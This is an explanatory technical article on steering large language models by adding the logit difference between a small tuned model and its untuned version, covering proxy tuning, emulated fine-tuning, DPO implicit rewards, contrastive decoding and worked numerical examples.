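# Steering Large Language Models with the Logit Difference between a Small Tuned Model and Its Untuned Version

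## Background: next-token scores, fine-tuning, and the idea of subtracting one model from another

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually train it first on a vast body of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or do a particular job. This second stage, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

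Steering with a logit difference aims to get the effect of fine-tuning a large model without changing its weights. It uses two versions of a small model, one fine-tuned and one not. At each generation step, the method subtracts the untuned small model's next-token scores from the tuned one's and adds the difference to the large model's scores. This requires running both small models alongside the large one and having access to the large model's scores.

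### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may take several. In an example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues' *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), "unicorn" splits into "unic" and "orn". Model families split words differently, so the 500th entry in one vocabulary may be unrelated to the 500th in another.

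Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. This number is the logit, the raw score of that entry as a candidate for the next token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

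where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The sum under the line is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities add to one. Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Add 2 to the last logit and the probabilities become about 42%, 16% and 42%, so a modest change in one score has lifted the least likely token to a tie for first place.

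A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding an amount *d* to a single logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^d$ before the division in the softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the constant cancels in the division. At any one position, a model's logits and log-probabilities differ only by such a constant, so researchers use either one when they add or subtract the scores of several models.

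To write a sentence, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90%. Many programs also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it.

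According to Li and colleagues, searches for the most probable text tend to produce short, repetitive passages, while sampling lets the effects of unlucky draws add up until the text drifts off topic.

### Base models, tuned models and the distance between them

A base model has been through only the first stage of training, and it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the second stage, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then drifts through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model of the same size, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the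 right name, and the visible effect of tuning is in what they write after it.

Developers can tune a model in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a curated set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get more reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from the same kind of comparisons with a simple loss function (the quantity that training reduces), without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with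 verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, so the language model receives a reward only when, for instance, its answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Developers often apply these methods in sequence, so "untuned" is a relative term. A model has usually had supervised fine-tuning before it goes through DPO. The reference model is whichever model a given round of tuning started from.

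Reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward can drive a model towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, weighted by probability under *P*, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under *P* than under *Q*. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, if a tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and its reference model gives them 50% each, the divergence of the tuned model from the reference is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. With the models' roles swapped, it is about 0.51, so the order matters. In RLHF, the training objective is the average reward minus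 a multiple of this divergence, and the multiple controls how far the tuned model can move from the reference. The logarithm inside the sum, computed for a single token or response, is the log-ratio, which some researchers interpret as a reward in its own right.

### Expensive tuning and private weights

Tuning has generally taken much less computation than pretraining, but it still takes a lot. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU-hours (hours on the specialised processors that train neural networks) on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Olmo 3 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, has only 32 billion weights. Its developers ran the supervised stage at four different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or nearly 37,000 GPU-hours in total. They later continued the reinforcement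 learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 more GPU-hours.

Lambert estimates that working out the recipe takes easily 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final few runs. The Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion weights before it had its final model. Much of the work of tuning is therefore already done on small models, which makes it appealing to transfer the result to a large model without repeating the training there.

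Private weights are a harder obstacle, because outsiders cannot tune a model whose weights are secret unless its owner sells tuning as a service, which the owner can later withdraw. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will be unable to create new tuning jobs. By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes an interface through which customers tune models with a few lines of code, without the infrastructure team and GPUs of their own that they once needed. Expense is therefore probably a weaker reason to avoid direct tuning than it was in 2023, at least for models on such services. Secret weights are as strong a reason as ever, but steering helps with them only if the owner releases the model's token scores.

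### Earlier uses of the subtraction

The idea of correcting one model with the difference between two others is older than the chatbots it is now used on. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, used it to adapt a translation system to a new subject. Such a system learns from parallel text, the same sentences in two languages, which is scarce in fields like medicine. Medical text in a single language is easier to find, so the researchers trained one language model on text from the new field and another on text from the translation system's original field. For each candidate word, they subtracted the second model's log-probability from the first's, multiplied the difference by a constant and added it to the translation system's log-probability.

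The researchers subtracted because a language model and a translation system do different jobs, so their scores are hard to mix directly. They expected that the change from one field to another would still look similar in both. To check, they trained both kinds of system on law and on medicine, and found that the law-minus-medicine differences for 100 words common in both fields were roughly correlated between the two kinds.

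The translation scores support the same reasoning. A German–English system trained on legal text scored 13.60 on medical text by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Adding the medical language model without subtracting anything raised the score to 13.74, while adding the difference raised it to 16.39. All three scores are low, and the corrected system rarely produced word pieces that were absent from its original parallel text. For example, it translated a question about why the drug Abilify had been approved as "why has been approved?", omitting the drug's name.

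*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied the subtraction to language models themselves to control toxicity and sentiment. Liu and colleagues explained that models had grown so large that most researchers could no longer afford to retrain them. Their large model was GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another, the "anti-expert", on comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. At each token, they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by a number, here called the strength α, and added the result to the large model's logits.

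The anti-expert was useful even though the expert had learned from clean comments. On harmless prompts, sampling from the non-toxic expert alone reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts only from 52% to 46%, as judged by an automatic classifier. Subtracting the anti-expert's scores reduced it to 13%. Both small models had learned what online comments look like, so the subtraction largely cancelled what they shared and left the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text.

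*DExperts* also reported two results that matter for later work. First, the correcting models could be much smaller than the model they corrected. A pair built on GPT-2 Small cut the toxic share to 12%, slightly lower than a pair built on GPT-2 Large did, though the text became less fluent. Second, the method worked on GPT-3 Ada, even though OpenAI's interface released only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Reweighting those tokens cut the toxic share from 52% to 11%.

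Human raters saw a smaller effect. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's own only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two about equally fluent. The two toxicity measures are not directly comparable, because the classifier's figure counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, while the raters compared continuations one pair at a time.

Contrastive decoding, a method from Li and colleagues, subtracts the log-probabilities of a small base model from those of a large one, without fine-tuning either. For example, the small model can be Meta's OPT-125M, with 125 million weights, and the large one OPT-13B, with 13 billion. Small models repeat themselves and become incoherent more often than large ones, so a token to which the large model gives a much higher probability than the small one is likely to reflect what the large model does better. When human raters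 compared texts for coherence, they chose those from contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as those from nucleus sampling.

Choosing tokens by the raw difference causes two problems. First, the difference can be very large for implausible tokens. In one context, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's was so much lower that "NetMessage" had the highest difference of any token. Second, the difference is close to zero when both models are correctly confident. After "unic", both give "orn" a probability near 99%, so the difference is tiny and worse continuations score higher. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice, which leaves only "orn" after "unic".

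Researchers have since used such subtractions for many purposes, including reducing toxicity and hallucinations (fluent but false statements), according to *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026). *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens the written reasoning of a 32-billion-weight model by adding the difference between the scores from a "brief" and a "verbose" run of one 0.6-billion-weight model to its own scores. This made the reasoning 31% shorter overall. Adjustments of the same size to randomly chosen tokens changed its length by 1%, so the effect came from which tokens' scores the small model raised or lowered.

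Most of these methods target one property of the text. Two groups independently proposed using the subtraction to approximate fine-tuning in general. They subtract the scores of a small untuned model from those of its tuned version, so the difference contains whatever the tuning changed, and nobody has to name the property in advance. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (October 2023). They derived it from reinforcement learning and mainly wanted to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. Alisa Liu, who had also led the work on *DExperts*, introduced proxy tuning with Han and colleagues in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (January 2024). They wanted to customise models that are too large to tune or whose weights are private.

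## The reward hidden in the difference between a tuned and an untuned model

Emulated fine-tuning starts from the training objective of RLHF, which has an exact solution. Rearranging this solution gives a reward function, called the implicit reward, which depends only on the probabilities of a tuned model and its untuned version.

### From a reward to a tuned model

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a complete response, $\pi(y|x)$ the probability that a model gives that response, and $r(x,y)$ the response's reward. For each prompt, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that makes

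$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

as large as possible. Here β is the multiple that penalises distance from the reference model $\pi_{ref}$. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the normaliser.

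The proof in *Direct Preference Optimization* takes only a few lines. By the definition of $\pi^*$, the product $\pi_{ref}\,e^{r/\beta}$ equals $Z\pi^*$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is greatest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The proof allows $\pi$ to be any probability distribution, but real training adjusts the weights of a finite network with an approximate algorithm, so it only comes near $\pi^*$.

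Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, Z is 2.79, and the optimal probabilities are 18%, 29% and 53%. With β = 5, the optimal probabilities are 43%, 31% and 26%, which are much closer to the reference model's.

With no penalty, all the probability would go to C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they point out, because no mixture of responses can score higher than the single best one. They therefore interpret the solution $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Fine-tuning approximates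 the posterior by changing weights, while decoding-time methods, including steering with a small pair, try to sample from it by changing how an existing model generates text. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account is little help in choosing training settings.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

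Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)}$$

In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is the original reward minus log Z, which is 1.03, so the gaps between them are still exactly 1. We can therefore use the log-ratio to rank answers to the same question, but not to compare answers to different questions, because Z depends on the question.

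The sign of a log-ratio also means little by itself. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is always negative once the two models differ, because it equals minus the divergence of the reference from the tuned model. The supervised fine-tuning before DPO often uses the preferred responses, and this result explains why their probability then falls on average during DPO, even as the gap between them and the rejected responses widens.

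### Any tuned model has an implicit reward

Mitchell and colleagues reverse the derivation above, which started from a reward and arrived at a tuned model. They start from any tuned model $\pi_{ft}$ and define its reward as $\beta \log(\pi_{ft}/\pi_{ref})$. Substituting this reward into the solution makes the exponential factor equal to $\pi_{ft}/\pi_{ref}$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving $\pi_{ft}$, which already sums to one, so $Z = 1$. The tuned model is therefore exactly the best model for that reward. This requires only that the reference model give every response some probability, which the softmax guarantees.

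This argument applies no matter how the developers tuned the model. One of the models that Mitchell and colleagues used was Vicuna, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Its training involved no reward, but it still has an implicit reward.

The result is an identity, and it would hold equally for a badly tuned model. If someone tuned a model to insult its users, that model would also be optimal for its own implicit reward, which would be high for insults. The identity does not determine β either, since doubling β doubles every reward and leaves the same model optimal. (Changing β while holding the reward fixed does produce a different model, and that is one way to control the strength of steering.)

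The identity also does not show that the reward will work on another model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that the reference model inside the reward can differ from the model whose output one wants to change, so a small pair can supply the reward for a large model. The mathematics allows this substitution but does not guarantee that the result will resemble a tuned large model. Methods that apply the correction and its normaliser one token at a time introduce further approximation.

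DPO gives the log-ratio real content by fitting it to preference data. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Because Z cancels within each pair, the log-ratio can stand in for the reward. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

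$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the log-ratio of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the current log-ratio puts in the wrong order. When researchers raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word. After DPO, the implicit reward estimates human preferences, and researchers can check it on comparisons held out of training.

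### Splitting the reward over tokens

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the implicit reward splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t|x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t|x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the response is "Paris", a full stop, and the marker that ends the text. With invented probabilities and β = 1, the sum looks like this:

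| Token | Tuned model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Full stop | 45% | 60% | −0.29 |
| End of text | 75% | 5% | 2.71 |
| Whole response | 27% | 0.6% | 3.81 |

The tuned model is 45 times as likely as the reference to give this response, and the logarithm of 45 is 3.81. Most of the reward comes from stopping, as expected when the reference is a base model that tends to keep writing after the answer. The full stop has a negative reward because the tuned model is more likely than the reference to continue the sentence.

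The total does not determine how the reward is divided among the tokens, so a row does not necessarily show how good its token is. Moving one unit of reward from the full stop to "Paris" would leave the total at 3.81. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a family of token rewards leads to the same preferences and the same best model. Its members differ only by amounts that cancel as the text goes on, apart from a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio is the member that measures how much a token improves or worsens the prospects for the whole response. Weak-to-strong search therefore uses its sum over part of a response to estimate how well the response is going. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the factor by which proxy tuning multiplies each candidate token's probability measures the same change in prospects under the small models' reward.

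The evidence that splitting the reward among individual words is informative comes mostly from examples. The researchers used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on comparisons between whole summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had received an offer of 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became 250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The log-ratios of the altered words stood out, while those of the other words changed little. The training data did not label individual words as right or wrong, so the model had learned to locate the errors without such labels. A few such cases do not show how often this works.

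### Ranking responses to new prompts

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the log-ratio with the usual kind of reward model, called an explicit reward model. This has one extra layer that turns the hidden representation of a prompt and response, the list of numbers the network computes for the text, into a score. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio as its score. The researchers built both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. They measured accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response got the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%.

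Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if its probability of producing a correct response grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a probability that starts out tiny can stay tiny. This contradicts a common explanation for why earlier studies found that implicit models do worse than explicit ones, which was that an implicit model must learn to produce good responses, whereas an explicit one only needs to recognise them.

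They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. The implicit model, built from a one-billion-weight language model, could not produce any valid routes, but on new networks it told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

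The researchers attribute this to implicit models depending more on exact wording. They worked out how one training step on a pair of responses changes the score of another response, keeping the hidden representations fixed to simplify the mathematics. In both kinds of model, the change depends on how similar the representations are, and these tend to reflect meaning, but in an implicit model it also depends on whether the responses share tokens. If two different tokens are both likely in the same places, as synonyms often are, rewarding one can lower the score of the other. In a simpler case where every response is one token long, they prove that an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on responses that were not in its training data, while an explicit model can do much better.

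A small experiment shows the effect clearly. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned these preferences perfectly. On new prompts with paraphrased responses, however, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit models 1.9%, which means the implicit models almost always preferred the response that disagreed.

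Results on realistic data are more mixed. The researchers trained six models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on general chat and separately on mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on unseen comparisons, some of the same kind as the training data and some different.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same kind, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
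| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points worse on similar material and ten points better on mathematics and code. The subtraction probably does not cause the weakness, since removing the reference model from the score did not explain the gap. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the advantage on mathematics and code to future work.

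These results apply most directly to methods that use a pair of small models to rank text written by a large model, because the large model will often phrase things differently from the small model's training data. Methods that correct each next token compare candidates that follow the same text, rather than ranking finished responses. In those methods, the same dependence on wording would probably pull the output towards the small model's phrasing.

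### Scoring unfinished responses

The log-ratio is attractive for judging reasoning step by step because it can be split into parts. People or programs can often check a final answer easily, but labelling every step of a solution takes a lot of work. An existing approach, the implicit process reward model, trains the total log-ratio of a solution to predict whether the final answer is correct, then uses the parts of that total to score individual steps.

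Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training on judgements of whole responses constrains only the total reward. Many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the same outcome, so a step's score may reflect its formatting or anything else that correlates with success. The problem affects pairs trained this way, including DPO pairs. Supervised fine-tuning fits the probability of each next token directly, but it does not fit a reward.

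The second problem is that the running total tends to grow with length. Averaged over the tuned model's own output, the log-ratio at each position is the tuned model's divergence from the reference, which is never negative. *LaSeR* (2025) plots the running total for 32 attempts by a 7-billion-weight reasoning model at a single competition problem, and in every attempt the total tended to rise with the number of tokens. Incorrect solutions are generally longer than correct ones, so a high total can indicate an incorrect solution.

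Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but change what it learns to represent. At every point in a solution, they divide its running total by the number of tokens so far and train this average to predict whether the finished solution will be correct. Each point becomes a positive example if the solution is correct and a negative one if it is not. A positive example means only that this particular attempt succeeded when continued from that point, so a correct solution may still contain unsound steps.

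The repair was tested on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the faulty step in a written solution. Performance is measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. With a reward model built on the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3, the older implicit method scored 25.4, a DPO-trained log-ratio scored 27.8, and the repaired version scored 39.1. An explicit model trained to score steps reached 38.2. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, the gain was smaller, from 42.2 for the older implicit method to 45.6 for the repaired version.

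The repair mattered less for choosing the best of several finished solutions, where it raised average accuracy from 25.1% to 28.1% with the smallest model and from 46.7% to 46.8% with the 8-billion-weight one. This fits the paper's diagnosis, because the older training already constrained the total for a finished response. The log-ratio can judge unfinished text reasonably well, but an ordinary tuned pair has not had the training needed to do so reliably.

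### Noise from very unlikely tokens

Another difficulty is that the log-ratio can be large for tokens to which both models give almost no probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and another gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9. If the probability of a plausible token goes from 20% to 60%, the log-ratio is only 1.1. Sorting the vocabulary by log-ratio therefore puts junk tokens at the top, which is why "NetMessage" came first in Li and colleagues' example.

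Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ran into this while using the implicit reward to compare models. Their remedy is to weight each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With *p* and *q* for a token's probability under the first and second model, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

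The plausible token now scores 0.44 and the junk token about three billionths.

To check the measure, they tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer questions about the greatest thing in the world with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tried eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and the copy. The raw log-ratio failed to put all ten words at the top. Four others, including the mixture-weighted version, succeeded when the test prompts had the same format as the training data. Without that format, the mixture-weighted version tied for best with a version weighted by the tuned model's probability alone. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models only reverses the sign of every score.

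Steering with a small pair is similar to this weighting because it multiplies each token's ratio by the large model's probability for that token. A junk token stays nearly impossible if the large model also gives it a near-zero probability. The protection is weaker when the models give low probability to different tokens. A log-ratio of 6.9 multiplies a token's weight by about 1,000, enough to make a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a serious candidate.

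Christian and colleagues also applied the formula to models from different companies, neither of which came from the other. They scored one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" for the move from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried. The two families' base models already differed in the same direction on related words, so part of the reward came from pretraining. For steering, the untuned half of a small pair therefore has to be the model the tuned half started from. If it is only a similar model, the correction will also contain the differences between their pretraining.

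## Combining three models at every token: the formula, an example, the cost and the access needed

Once there is a small tuned model and the exact model it was tuned from, steering a large model takes only a little arithmetic at each token. Let L, S⁺ and S⁻ be the logits that the large model, the small tuned model and the small untuned model compute for the same position. The next token then comes from the distribution

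$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[L + \alpha\,(S^+ - S^-)\right]$$

The strength α is 1 by default. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main proxy-tuning experiments for simplicity. Mitchell and colleagues derived emulated fine-tuning (EFT) without any such multiplier, and they count the absence of a setting to adjust as an improvement on contrastive decoding. In full, the procedure is:

1. Give all three models the prompt and whatever part of the response exists so far.
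2. Have each model compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, subtract S⁻ from S⁺, multiply the difference by α and add it to L.
4. Apply the softmax to the totals and pick a token by greedy decoding, sampling or any other decoding method.
5. Append that token to the text in front of all three models, and repeat until the chosen token is the end-of-text marker.

The small models only score possible next tokens for the text that the combination has produced so far, so all three models always work from the same response. The models must also share a vocabulary, unless the developer adds a way to translate between vocabularies. The small pair can come from a different model family than the large model.

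The three models' prompts can differ, however. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on questions enclosed in special markers, so in the proxy-tuning experiments Liu and colleagues gave the small chat model a prompt with these markers and gave the two base models plain text. On TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions, they also gave the chat model a paragraph of instructions to be helpful and honest and not to share false information. The base models did not get these instructions, so on that benchmark the difference S⁺ − S⁻ included the effects of both the instructions and the tuning.

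### Adding logits and multiplying probabilities

Proxy tuning adds logits, while EFT multiplies probabilities. At each position, Mitchell and colleagues take the large model's probability for a token, multiply it by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, and divide by a normaliser. The two calculations give the same result, because a model's logits and log-probabilities at one position differ only by a constant. With $C_M$ for the constant of model *M*, the total for token *i* becomes

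$$\log p_L(i) + \alpha\left[\log p_{S^+}(i) - \log p_{S^-}(i)\right] + \left[C_L + \alpha\,(C_{S^+} - C_{S^-})\right]$$

The last bracket does not depend on *i*, so the softmax cancels it, leaving

$$p(i) \propto p_L(i)\left[\frac{p_{S^+}(i)}{p_{S^-}(i)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives this derivation for a method that uses the same rule for unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. One of its two small models is trained without the unwanted data and the other with it. Whatever the pair's purpose, the ratio in the formula raises or lowers a token's probability in proportion to the small models' disagreement, and the large model's probability barely changes where they agree because the ratio is close to 1.

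### Where the approximation lies

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains the rule with an identity. The logits of a tuned large model equal the logits of the base model plus the difference between the two:

$$L_{tuned} = L + (L_{tuned} - L)$$

This identity holds for any two models, but finding the difference in the bracket would require tuning the large model. Proxy tuning uses S⁺ − S⁻ instead, so the quality of the result depends on how closely S⁺ − S⁻ matches that difference. The identity also explains why 1 is the natural value of α. If the large model were the same as the small untuned one, α = 1 would reproduce the small tuned model exactly, and other values would overshoot it or fall short.

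EFT makes a second approximation. The normaliser for whole responses is impossible to compute in practice, so Mitchell and colleagues normalise over the vocabulary at each token. Suppose a response has two tokens, the rule makes A and B equally likely as the first, and the weights at the second position add up to 0.8 after A and 1.2 after B before normalising. Token-by-token sampling starts with A half the time, but the whole-response formula would do so only 40% of the time, because responses that begin with A have less total weight. Normalising at each step therefore ignores how the small pair's scores would reweight the text still to come. If the large model and the small untuned model were identical, these sums would always be 1 and the two versions would agree.

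### A worked example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate EFT with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born (Paris, in 1955). The example here follows theirs, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only four tokens. The prompt introduces Ma and asks "Where was he born?"

| Token | Large base (L) | Small untuned (S⁻) | Small tuned (S⁺) | Ratio S⁺/S⁻ | L × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
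| Paris | 30% | 20% | 40% | 2 | 0.600 | 73% |
| Boston | 5% | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 0.113 | 14% |
| 1955 | 60% | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.060 | 7% |
| The | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.050 | 6% |

The weights in the sixth column add up to 0.82, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. On its own, the large base model would most often produce 1955, which is true of Ma but does not answer the question. The small tuned model would most often produce Boston, which is the right kind of answer but false. The combination gives Paris a probability of 73%, although none of the three models alone ranked Paris first.

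The small pair makes the output favor a place over a date by cutting the weight of 1955 to a tenth. It raises Boston slightly more than Paris, but Paris stays ahead because the large model gives it six times the probability of Boston. For Boston to draw level, the pair would have had to raise it by a factor of 12 instead of 2.25. A small model's factual errors can therefore do little harm where the large model is confident, and more where it is unsure.

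The sum L + (S⁺ − S⁻), a large base model plus the effect of tuning, can also be read as S⁺ + (L − S⁻), a small tuned model plus the effect of larger pretraining. In the example, the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small one's is 1.5 for Paris, 0.25 for Boston, 1.2 for 1955 and 0.5 for "The". Multiplying the small tuned model's probabilities by these ratios gives the same weights as before, 0.600, 0.113, 0.060 and 0.050. Here, the small tuned model answers in the right form, and the difference between the two base models changes the top answer from Boston to Paris.

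L − S⁻ is the subtraction from contrastive decoding, here applied to a third model. Mitchell and colleagues call this use of EFT up-scaling, because it gives a small tuned model the benefit of a larger model's pretraining. Grouping the terms this way does not change the output, but it may suggest why steering can give poor results. When Liu and colleagues steered general base models with a small code model, the result was usually no better at programming than the small model alone. They suspect that the extra general pretraining in L − S⁻ adds little to a model that is already specialised.

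### Unlikely tokens with huge ratios

Very unlikely tokens can spoil the combination when their ratios are huge. Suppose the vocabulary in the example had a fifth token, a stray fragment of computer code, to which the large model gives a probability of 0.1%, the small tuned model 0.01% and the small untuned model 0.00001%. The ratio S⁺/S⁻ is 1,000, so the fragment's weight is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, compared with 0.6 for Paris. After normalising, the fragment would have a probability of about 55%.

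The danger comes mainly from the small untuned model, because the formula divides by its probability. Whether that model gives a token a probability of 0.00001% or 0.001% has almost no effect on the text it writes by itself, and training does little to make such small probabilities accurate. In the formula, however, the difference changes the token's weight a hundredfold.

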